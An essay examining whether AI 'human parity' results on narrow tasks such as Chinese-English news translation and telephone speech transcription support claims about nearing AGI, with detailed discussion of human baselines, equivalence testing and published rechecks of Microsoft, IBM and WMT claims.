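# Human parity on narrow tasks and the question of a measurable threshold for AGI

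## Narrow tasks, general intelligence and the argument that links them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide that range must be and which people should set the standard, and they have no test for AGI that the whole field accepts. Much of the evidence that reaches the public therefore concerns AI systems that do as well as people at one task, which developers call human parity. Microsoft researchers claimed it in 2016 for transcribing telephone conversations, and developers have made similar claims for translating news, classifying images and answering questions about a text. Many readers take each announcement as a step towards AGI, and in 2026 four academics argued that AGI had already arrived.

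### The basic terms

A narrow task is one bounded piece of work with its own score. Transcribing a recorded phone call is an example, because the job is limited to the recording and anyone with a careful transcript can count the wrong words. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a grid that sorts systems by how well they perform and how broadly. It defines narrow as a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and general as a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with an extra column. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is near the top of the narrow column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks it as "Virtuoso", the level at which a system performs like the top 1% of skilled adults.

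A program built for one task cannot switch to another. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a person usually has to reprogram a narrow system when its context or instructions change even slightly. But a general chatbot can take the same reading test as a program built only for that test, so the score alone does not show how versatile a system is.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace the practice to the 1960s, when buyers ran standard programs on rival computers before choosing one. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, brought a version of it to language technology. Teams used the same public training data, competed at the same task and sent their entries to a referee for scoring.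 The early tasks, speech recognition and machine translation, had practical uses. Later benchmarks were presented as broader. GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and Fei-Fei Li described ImageNet, her team's large collection of labelled photographs, as an attempt to map the entire world of objects.

A raw score means little without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The choice of group strongly affects how impressive a model looks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70% and leading models have scored 85 to 88%, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. Passers-by would presumably do far worse than the specialists, so the same models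 would look more impressive against them. For comparisons with AGI in mind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the machine. Romero and colleagues prefer to estimate how the whole world's population would score.

AGI is harder to illustrate because researchers do not agree that any machine is an example. The closest everyday comparison is a capable office temp, who can work at a law firm on Monday and in a hospital's records department on Tuesday, learning each job from a short briefing. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper to describe systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues report that Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term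 again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

Current definitions of AGI differ mostly in the standard they set, and a system could meet the mildest while falling well short of the strictest. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare the machine with a well-educated adult. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

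### From a parity result to AGI

The inference from a parity result to AGI sounds like a single step. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A system does as well as people on a test.
2. The test measures the ability it is named after.
3. Such abilities, gathered together, amount to general intelligence or foretell it.
4. General capability has a level that can be measured, and crossing that level marks AGI.

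The conclusion is that parity results show how near AGI is.

SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, is a convenient example for working through the argument. It has ten language tasks, each with a human baseline. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) compared the five leading systems with those baselines. On MultiRC, which involves judging candidate answers to questions about a short passage, people scored 81.8 and the best system scored 89.6. At least one system outscored people on six of the ten tasks. If the comparison was fair, premise 1 holds for those six.

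Nothing so far concerns reading in the ordinary sense. A journalist who writes that computers now read better than people has added premise 2, that marking answers true or false on short passages measures reading comprehension. It may, but the test may also reward skill at spotting answers that look right, and the score would not distinguish that skill from comprehension.

Premise 3 then has to link reading to general intelligence, and it can do so in two ways. General intelligence might consist of abilities such as reading, in which case parity on each ability would be part of general intelligence. Or parity might be a sign of general intelligence without being part of it, as a good school report is a sign of a bright child. The first version fails to account for the whole of general intelligence if the list of abilities is incomplete, while the second fails if machines can get high scores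 without the other abilities that accompany them in people.

The 2023 SuperGLUE results are a small example of how parity on a task and breadth of ability don't always go together. Developers had tuned the record-setting systems for the benchmark's tasks. On COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect, all five leading systems scored above 97 and people scored 100. ChatGPT, which could do a far wider range of tasks, scored 58. General models have since passed expert baselines, as the GPQA scores show, so the pattern was temporary.

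Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it is implied by the word "near", which assumes an end point. Someone could accept that systems read, translate and reason as well as people, and that these abilities belong to general intelligence, and still deny that any score marks the arrival of AGI. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. On such a view, a parity result can still show progress, but it cannot show how much further there is to go unless someone first chooses an end point.

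If any of the four steps fails, parity results no longer support the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because AGI could be close for reasons unrelated to human baselines. Shah and colleagues, for example, expect progress to continue mainly because of growth in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms.

### Who argues this way, and who resists

Advocates tend to make only parts of the argument. Raji and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as an example of treating better ImageNet scores as progress towards general-purpose AI. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give a longer version that begins with superhuman results on single tasks (chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, predicting the shape of proteins). They then describe a trend towards general systems, from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1, a single model that reached the 89th percentile in competitive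 programming and exceeded doctoral-level accuracy on science questions. They expect superhuman ability to spread to more and more tasks and conclude that AI need not stop at the human level, but they treat the date of AGI as uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues provide the total score that premise 3 requires and the threshold that premise 4 requires. They count ten areas of ability for 10% each, with speech recognition as one small item under hearing, and take a total of 100% to mean AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the boldest case, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Johnson reported for the University of California that they judge AGI by a series of increasingly demanding tests and think current models have passed enough of them.

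Critics often accept the scores but dispute what they mean. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets this objection beside the claims of general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is a logical error, because general intelligence is only one possible cause of the answer. On this view, benchmarks are fine where the task itself is the goal, such as reading medical images correctly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, on which GPT-4 did well. The exam is informative about people because those who pass tend to have other abilities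 that legal work requires, but a machine that passes may not have them. Raji and colleagues also object to the choice of tasks. They argue that a benchmark of general ability should follow some theory of what the ability consists of, and that the collections they examined look more like whatever tasks were available to their makers.

### Two questions that readers confuse

Whether a given parity claim is true is a separate question from what it would imply, and answering one does not settle the other.

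Declerck and colleagues mainly examined whether the claims were true. They found that SuperGLUE's creators had often scored people on a small sample of the items and machines on the full set. For one task, the human sample was 3% of the test. Some of the people had earned $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to concentrate. The researchers concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They added that they could not claim people were still ahead either, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

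A claim of human parity can be beyond dispute and still provide very little evidence about AGI, as chess shows. The best program had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Shah and colleagues convert this gap into an expected win rate of 98.8% for the machine. But Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion in 1997, and its victory did not lead to a machine that could do office work.

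It is also a mistake to conclude that AGI must be further off than people thought when a critic shows that the human baseline on some test was too low. The correction changes what we know about the people who took the test, but the system can do exactly what it could before.

### Forecasts, policy and contracts

A forecaster who accepts all four premises should expect AGI sooner each time a new parity result holds up, while one who rejects premise 3 has much less reason to change their forecast. Policymakers must also decide whether to accept the premises, with less time to study them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which researchers prepared for governments, described general-purpose AI as nearing or surpassing human performance on some metrics, "with debated implications". Burnell and colleagues argue that the lack of agreed measurements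 makes effective rules harder to write.

Money has also depended on the answer. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced for its partnership with OpenAI, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and the companies' revenue-share arrangement would last until it did. An earlier agreement had tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to press reports. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would instead run through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". It cited greater predictability as a benefit and did not mention AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) interpreted the new wording as the end of the AGI clause.

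## What human parity means, and how translation tested the claim

Premise 1 in the argument from parity to AGI is that a system does as well as people on a test. "As well as" can mean several things, and a reader can't tell from the word "parity" which one a developer has shown. Translation is a good example of how much the difference matters. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed parity for translating Chinese news into English and released their data, and other researchers then had the same translations re-rated under different conditions.

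### Four claims under one name

Suppose that people and a machine take the same test, and let Δ be the machine's average score minus the people's. A claim of parity or of "superhuman" performance may then mean any of the following:

- No significant difference: a statistical test could not rule out that Δ is zero.
- Equivalence within a margin: Δ lies between −d and +d, where d is a difference small enough to ignore.
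- Superiority on average: a statistical test shows that Δ is above zero.
- Superiority to the best people: the machine outscores the strongest individuals as well as the average.

Chess programs beat the strongest players so regularly that no statistical test is needed to show their superiority. The evidence for parity in translation is much weaker. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) began with an intuitive definition, under which a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human one. For their experiment they used a statistical definition instead, under which a machine reaches parity if the difference between its scores and human scores is not statistically significant. They acknowledged some of this definition's limits. A machine can meet it without being better than people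 or free of errors, and may do worse on other languages or other kinds of text.

The definition also has a more basic weakness, which is that it counts the lack of a significant difference as parity. In a significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With few ratings or careless raters, hardly any result is surprising, so a researcher who finds no significant difference may have compared two equally good translators or may have run a poor test. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk remark in a footnote that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which Microsoft's definition does not require.

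An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims equality. The researcher first chooses the margin d, then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, and has to overturn it. In symbols, if the 90% confidence interval for Δ runs from L to U, the researcher may claim equivalence only if

−d < L and U < +d.

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One must rule out that the machine is worse by d or more, and the other that it is better by d or more. Leaving 5% off each end gives a 90% interval.

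An invented example shows how the two standards can lead to different conclusions. A machine scores one point below people on a 100-point scale, and the researchers have decided that differences under three points don't matter. The table gives the results for a small study and two larger ones, all with the same one-point gap.

| Size of study | 95% interval for Δ | No significant difference? | 90% interval for Δ | Equivalent within 3 points? |
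|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −5.9 to +3.9 | Yes | −5.1 to +3.1 | No |
| 9 times as many ratings | −2.6 to +0.6 | Yes | −2.4 to +0.4 | Yes |
| 36 times as many ratings | −1.8 to −0.2 | No | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes |

If parity means "no significant difference", the machine has parity in the small study but not in the largest one, even though its translations are the same. A developer who wants to announce parity therefore has a reason to keep the study small. The equivalence test gives the developer a reason to make the study larger, because only a precise result can show parity.

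Researchers still have to justify the margin, d. A difference that nobody would mind in a hotel review could be unacceptable in a medicine leaflet, and a researcher who picks d after seeing the results can make almost any result count as equivalence. Averages also hide the spread of errors, so a machine could pass by matching the human average while making a few disastrous mistakes that no professional would make.

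### Choosing the people

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that presented a human baseline and 305 that did not. Those who design a baseline have to decide who takes the test, under what conditions, and how to turn their answers into one score.

A test of human parity in translation depends on both the translators who supply the human version and the raters who compare it with the machine's. Weak translators make parity easier to reach, and weak raters may not notice that the machine's version is worse.

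Microsoft's study illustrates the first problem because it included more than one human translation of the same texts. On the 100-point scale, the best Microsoft system averaged 69.0. A translation that Microsoft had commissioned from professionals averaged 68.5, which counted as parity. The translation that the contest organisers had supplied with the texts averaged 62.1, significantly below the machine. The same raters' scores therefore put the system either level with people or ahead of them, depending on which human translation was used for comparison.

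Pay and time affect the result because translators, unlike computers, get tired and bored. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, point out that people generally translate better when they have time to check their work or a reputation to protect. The same presumably goes for people who take a test or rate other people's work. The professional translators who rated texts for the 2018 study by Läubli and colleagues received $188.75 on average for judging 55 documents and 120 sentences, whereas the people behind some of SuperGLUE's human baselines were poorly paid.

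A "human" baseline can be partly machine translation, which blurs the comparison. Hassan and colleagues observed that crowd workers, who take small paid jobs online, often run a text through a translation website and then correct the output or leave it as it is. Microsoft told its own translators to work from scratch.

The human score also depends on how several people's answers are combined. Suppose that three people each get 70% of the questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 70%, but a majority vote among them would be right 78% of the time, and if a question counts as solved when any of the three solves it, the group scores 97%. A machine with 85% would beat the average and the majority vote but fall well below the pooled score. The gaps are usually smaller in practice because people tend to miss the same questions, but a headline that mentions only "human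 performance" doesn't specify which of these scores was used.

Researchers have begun to write rules for reporting such choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and which resources they could use. A developer who reports no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. These details don't guarantee that a baseline is fair, but they let readers see what kind of baseline was used.

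### Microsoft's claim

Microsoft took its texts from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest for translation systems. The 2017 test set contained 2,001 Chinese sentences from news articles. For each sentence, Microsoft's best system picked the most promising translation from those produced by nine models.

For each round of the evaluation, the researchers hired 15 bilingual crowd workers. Workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time, with one English translation, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Sentences from different articles appeared in random order. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed to spot them. They also converted the scores into standard deviations above or below each worker's average, because some people rate more generously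 than others.

They ran six rounds, three on the same sample of sentences and three on new samples, and collected at least 25,200 ratings. The study was careful by the standards of the field. Läubli and colleagues, who later disputed its conclusion, praised its precautions and the release of its data.

Over the three rounds on the same sample, Microsoft's best system scored 0.237 standard deviations above average and the commissioned human translation scored 0.220. The researchers found no significant difference and announced parity.

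The results on the fresh samples look less even. In each sample, the human translation scored higher than all three Microsoft systems in the comparison, but the researchers counted the result as a tie. In the last sample, the human translation led the best Microsoft system by 0.075, with at least 649 ratings for each translation. When the researchers pooled the three rounds on the first sample, with at least 1,827 ratings for each translation, one Microsoft system's lead of 0.070 over a human-corrected machine translation counted as significant. The two gaps are about the same size, but only the one with more ratings was significant, as one would expect from the "no significant difference" definition. This is only a rough check, because the two comparisons involve different sentences.

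Microsoft's raters also judged only accuracy, not whether the English read well, which would matter as much to a newspaper.

### What changed when others rated the same translations

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in English. WMT's organisers had translated them into Chinese so that they could use one test set in both directions. For those sentences, Microsoft's system was translating a translation back into its original language. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing (linguists call it translationese), and the researchers found that the sentences originally written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied on their measure.

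They then asked five people to rank three translations of each sentence: a human translation commissioned by Microsoft, Microsoft's machine translation and one from Google Translate. Two of the raters were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who spoke Chinese as their first language. The raters worked through 49 articles in order, could see the sentences before and after the one they were ranking, and made 6,675 pairwise judgements.

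On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and the Microsoft system 1.20, under a method that converts wins and losses into a single rating, much like chess ratings. That difference was statistically significant. On texts originally written in English, the system scored higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

Rater skill also affected the results. On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points above the machine's, while the other raters put the gap at 0.38, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.13 for the others. Neither figure is high, so even experts differ considerably in how they judge a translation.

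Later work suggests that non-expert raters are systematically biased. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tend to favour literal machine output and mark down human translations that depart from the reference (the human-made version they judge against). Adding more crowd workers would not correct this bias, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a preference that the raters share.

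Läubli and colleagues examined the role of context in a 2018 experiment. They showed professional translators human and machine translations of Chinese texts side by side. Four translators judged accuracy, and four judged whether the English read well. Some items were isolated sentences and others were whole articles.

When judging the accuracy of isolated sentences, raters preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human translation 41.4%, and called the rest ties. The difference was not significant, so on this point the professionals agreed with Microsoft's crowd workers. For whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine translation 37%, a significant difference. When judging fluency, raters preferred the human translation even for isolated sentences, by 51% to 32%.

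A six-sentence article about a phone app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one of those sentences alone has little reason to object, but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether the names referred to the same app.

The 2020 paper by Läubli and colleagues brings these experiments together and adds two more. In one, a bilingual researcher marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing where each translation came from. The researcher found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and in 81 of the commissioned human translator's. The machine chose wrong words more often and had particular trouble with word order.

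For the other experiment, the researchers ordered a second professional translation, which an editor polished into more natural English. Raters who compared the two human versions of whole articles for accuracy preferred the one Microsoft had commissioned by 64% to 27%, because the polishing had lost some content. The polished version was far more fluent than the machine translation but not significantly more accurate (raters preferred it by 50% to 41%). If Microsoft had hired this second translator, the test on whole articles would not have refuted its claim of parity in accuracy. The two competent professionals differed more from each other in accuracy than either did from the machine, so a test against one translator can't establish parity with translators in general.

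### How far the rechecks can be trusted

A defender of Microsoft could object that researchers who expect a gap will keep changing the design until they find one. Läubli and colleagues said they assumed human translation was still better and wanted to know which kind of test would show it. The samples were also small, with five raters in one experiment and four per condition in another, and all the texts were news translated from Chinese into English.

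Two further results make that objection less persuasive. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the ratings Microsoft had collected from its own crowd workers, keeping only the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation was significantly better there too, so the conclusion does not depend on a new set of raters with different habits.

The other result comes from translation into Czech, where a system at WMT in 2018 scored significantly higher than the human translation. A year later, WMT switched to original source texts and let raters see each sentence in context, and the human translation was significantly better than the same system. According to Läubli and colleagues, the human lead was largest when raters scored whole documents.

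A better defence of the machine is that the 2018 systems translated one sentence at a time. Much of what raters disliked in whole articles, such as a name that changed from one sentence to the next, came from that limitation. The rechecks therefore show that the parity claim was wrong for the system tested, but not that a system able to read the whole article would fail in the same way.

### The claims of 2019

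In 2019, WMT's organisers also reported that a Facebook system had matched human translators from German to English and from English to Russian, and had surpassed them from English to German. WMT had by then fixed the problem of translated source texts, but the raters were still crowd workers and researchers who saw one sentence at a time.

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had translators and other bilingual raters compare human and machine translations of about 300 sentences in each direction, with the surrounding text available. The table gives the share of judgements favouring each; the rest were ties.

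| Direction | WMT's claim | Translators (human / machine) | Other raters (human / machine) | Result of the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than people | 2 raters: 36.9% / 34.9% | 3 raters: 36.7% / 42.3% | No significant difference |
| English to Russian | Parity | 4 raters: 42.3% / 34.4% | 2 raters: 45.5% / 35.8% | People better |
| German to English | Parity | 2 raters: 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% | 1 rater: 19% / 66% | People better, according to the translators |

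For the German to English result, WMT had two human translations of the texts. It used one as the standard and scored the other, along with the machine's translation, by comparison with it. The machine's wording happened to be closer to the standard, so the second human translator may have lost points for wording things differently. When Toral asked translators to compare the two human versions directly, they preferred the one WMT had scored to the one it had used as the standard.

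English to German was the only direction in which parity held, and it held in the weak sense. The two translators chose the human version in 222 of the 432 judgements that were not ties, or 51.4%. If those judgements are treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 55%. With a margin of five percentage points either side of an even split, the result would just miss equivalence, because the upper end is slightly above 55%. It would pass with a margin of six points. The true interval is probably wider, since two people made all the judgements and they leaned in opposite directions. The results suggest that any difference was small, but two translators were too few to support a stronger conclusion.

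### A test in an insurance company

News is hard for machines to translate because the topics change every day. Companies translate much more repetitive material, and machines already did better on it in 2020. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) describe a blind study they ran in the language department of a multinational insurer. They trained their systems partly on texts from the same field and added the company's terminology. They then prepared documents in which a professional translator had translated half of the sentences and the machine had translated the other half.

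Ten of the company's translators corrected these documents. The researchers told them that a machine had produced everything, so that they would not spend time guessing which sentences were machine translations or judge those sentences more harshly. Correcting text is closer to ordinary work than the usual rating exercise, since an editor either has to change a sentence or can leave it alone.

From German into English, the translators changed 25% of the machine's sentences and 13% of the human ones. Into French, they changed 38% and 28%. Both differences were significant. Into Italian, they changed 20% of the machine's sentences and 27% of the human translator's, but the difference was not significant. They left most of the machine's sentences unchanged in all three language pairs.

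The raters also flagged wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors, and the human and machine sentences did not differ significantly in any of these categories. This is weak evidence for parity because the sample was so small. In the English texts, 15 of the machine's 150 sentences contained a wrong term, against 8 of the human translator's 150, and even this nearly twofold difference was not significant.

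The design may have made human translators look slightly worse than they were. Raters had instructions not to correct style, where a good translator might have done better than the machine. Mixing human and machine translations also created inconsistencies. In the French document, the human translator and the machine used different expressions for "sole proprietorship". The human's expression appeared after three uses of the machine's, and the rater marked it as an error. The rater was right in that case, since the machine had followed the company's terminology. But where the company had no official term, a rater could mark a good human choice as an error only because it came after the machine's.

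These results are more useful than a finding of parity to a company deciding whether to buy the system. The system saves most of the work, but someone still has to read the output.

### Where translation stands now

WMT has adopted much of the critics' advice and now has professional translators judge each translation against the source text. Translation systems have also improved greatly since 2020, which has created a problem for evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Easy texts can also produce a finding of no difference, because a competent translator and a brilliant one will both translate a simple sentence correctly.

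In the 2025 contest, people evaluated translations for about half of the 30 language pairs. According to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), 36 teams took part, and the budget typically allowed for human ratings of only 18 systems per language pair. The organizers used automatic scores to choose those systems and to set the final rank of the others.

The clearest recent comparison with a human translator is *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which used texts from the 2024 contest. Raters judged eight sets of translations, one of them human, using a more detailed procedure than WMT's. Machine systems scored higher than the human translation for accuracy, but the human translation scored clearly higher for fluency. This fits the doubts about Microsoft's claim, which rested on accuracy alone.

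The same study also bears on the definition of parity. WMT's ratings of that sample put seven of the eight entries in a single statistical tie, but the researchers' more detailed procedure separated the eight into seven distinct levels. Anyone using only WMT's ratings would have reported much more parity than the detailed procedure found. That procedure helped the machines as well as the human translator, because it also revealed the machines' lead in accuracy.

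*REBEAL* (2026) goes further, declaring in its full title that human references "are no longer the best translation". It ranks them among the machine entries in WMT evaluations in which experts marked individual errors. In 2022 those evaluations covered 13 to 16 systems per language pair. With that many competitors, one can finish above the human translator partly by luck, so losing first place is weaker evidence than a significant defeat by a particular system. Still, much has changed since 2018, when the dispute was over whether the best system could tie with a human translator.

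The evidence suggests that the best systems now match or beat ordinary commissioned translations for accuracy on some general texts, though human translations still read better. It doesn't show that these systems surpass the best translators, because the human translations used for comparison come from whoever took the job, working to the fee and deadline offered. For translation, Premise 1 has much stronger support now than it did when Microsoft announced human parity.

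The human translations used for comparison are changing too, because many professionals now start from a machine's draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic metric to rank the entries in the 2026 contest. Machine drafts corrected by a person came first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the ranking and behind the leading systems.

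An automatic metric may simply give higher scores to the kind of wording machines produce, and the paper leaves that question to the official evaluation, for which WMT (2026) uses human judges. If human raters agree with the metric, a developer can claim that its system outperforms translators who work alone, but will still have to concede that a translator with the same software does better.

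## Speech recognition: the parity claim and its checks

In 2016, Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing telephone conversations, based on how many words people and its system got wrong. Transcription seems to allow a fairer comparison than translation. A sentence can have many good translations, but a caller said one particular string of words, so anyone with an accurate transcript can count the errors. Other researchers then questioned nearly everything behind Microsoft's count, including the people it had used for comparison and the transcript it had treated as correct.

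### Counting wrong words

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a human-made reference and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller says "yeah we took the kids to the lake" and the machine writes "we took the kids to a lake house". It deleted "yeah", replaced "the" with "a" and inserted "house". That makes three errors against a reference of eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%.

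All three mistakes count the same, although only "house" changes the meaning. Insertions also add errors without adding to N, so a machine that writes many words nobody said can score above 100%. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, prefers the match error rate, which adds insertions to the denominator and can't exceed 100%. The example would score 3/9, or 33%. Most researchers still report WER.

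The reference transcript is a bigger problem than the formula. When people read aloud, the text they read from can serve as the reference. McGuire recounts that in 2015 Deep Speech 2, an earlier recogniser, made fewer errors than crowd workers on three sets of such recordings, two of newspaper articles and one of audiobooks. Phone calls have no script, so the reference is another human transcript, and McGuire calls measuring human accuracy against it "somewhat circular". A transcriber who shares the habits of whoever made the reference, such as writing down every "um", will score better than an equally good listener who doesn't.

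### Microsoft, IBM and Microsoft again

Microsoft used a test set that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put together in 2000. It has two parts, each with 40 speakers and more than 21,000 words. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes their conversations harder to follow.

For years researchers had quoted a human error rate of 4% on recorded phone conversations, but the figure traced back to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. A commercial vendor already transcribed dozens of hours of audio for Microsoft every week, with one person writing and another correcting. One week the researchers included the test calls without comment. The vendor's transcripts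 had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

The Switchboard lead amounts to about 20 words in 21,400. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) report no significant difference on either part on standard tests, so this was parity in the same weak sense as Microsoft's later claim for translation. They also report that the best single recogniser in Microsoft's combined system had a 6.4% error rate on Switchboard, so Microsoft had to combine several recognisers to match one transcriber and one checker.

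Researchers at IBM thought a 5.9% error rate was suspiciously high for professional transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues commissioned new transcripts of the same calls, and their best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's new system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, better than Microsoft's but worse than that transcriber's on both parts. The researchers concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but had not yet been reached, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

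Later in 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. The improved system used everything said earlier in a call to predict the next words. The announcement covered only Switchboard, not CallHome, where the same transcriber had beaten IBM's system by 3.5 points.

### Why the two human baselines differ

IBM wanted to measure the best that professional transcribers can do, whereas Microsoft wanted to measure their ordinary performance. IBM's vendor chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio and listened to it three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked the results.

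| Transcriber or system | WER on Switchboard | WER on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
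| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Stolcke and Droppo pointed out that IBM chose as its human benchmark the transcriber with the lowest error rate on the test itself. This makes human performance look slightly better, but the three transcribers whose work was checked averaged error rates of 5.3% and 7.4%, still lower than those of IBM's system.

Neither the choice of a winner nor the final check can explain the gap on CallHome. IBM's weakest transcriber, before anyone had corrected a word, scored 8.7% there, while Microsoft's corrected transcripts scored 11.3%. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that context made the difference. They learned from IBM's researchers that IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard short snippets from one side of the line, because its recogniser worked on those snippets. Someone who has listened to a family for several minutes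 knows the accents and the people they gossip about. (It didn't always help. IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" for "Bentsy" ten times.)

The transcribers' care could matter as much as context. On CallHome, Microsoft's vendor left out the word "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. A transcriber doesn't need to know the family to hear "and", but one in a hurry may not type it. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier measurement on similar calls in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. The Microsoft and IBM studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap came from context and how much from care.

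Stolcke and Droppo added that people could improve further if more transcribers took part or if they could discuss disagreements, and asked where to draw the line. There is no natural place to draw it, so the choice of baseline depends on the purpose. Microsoft's is better for a company that wants to replace its transcription vendor, because the company should compare the machine with that vendor. IBM's is better for a claim about what people are able to hear.

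### An equivalence test on Switchboard

Stolcke and Droppo published enough figures to attempt an equivalence test. They averaged error rates over speakers instead of over words. On Switchboard, the average was 6.1% for the machine (standard deviation 2.8 points) and 6.2% for Microsoft's vendor (standard deviation 3.4 points). Speakers who were harder for the machine to transcribe were usually harder for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 across about 40 speakers.

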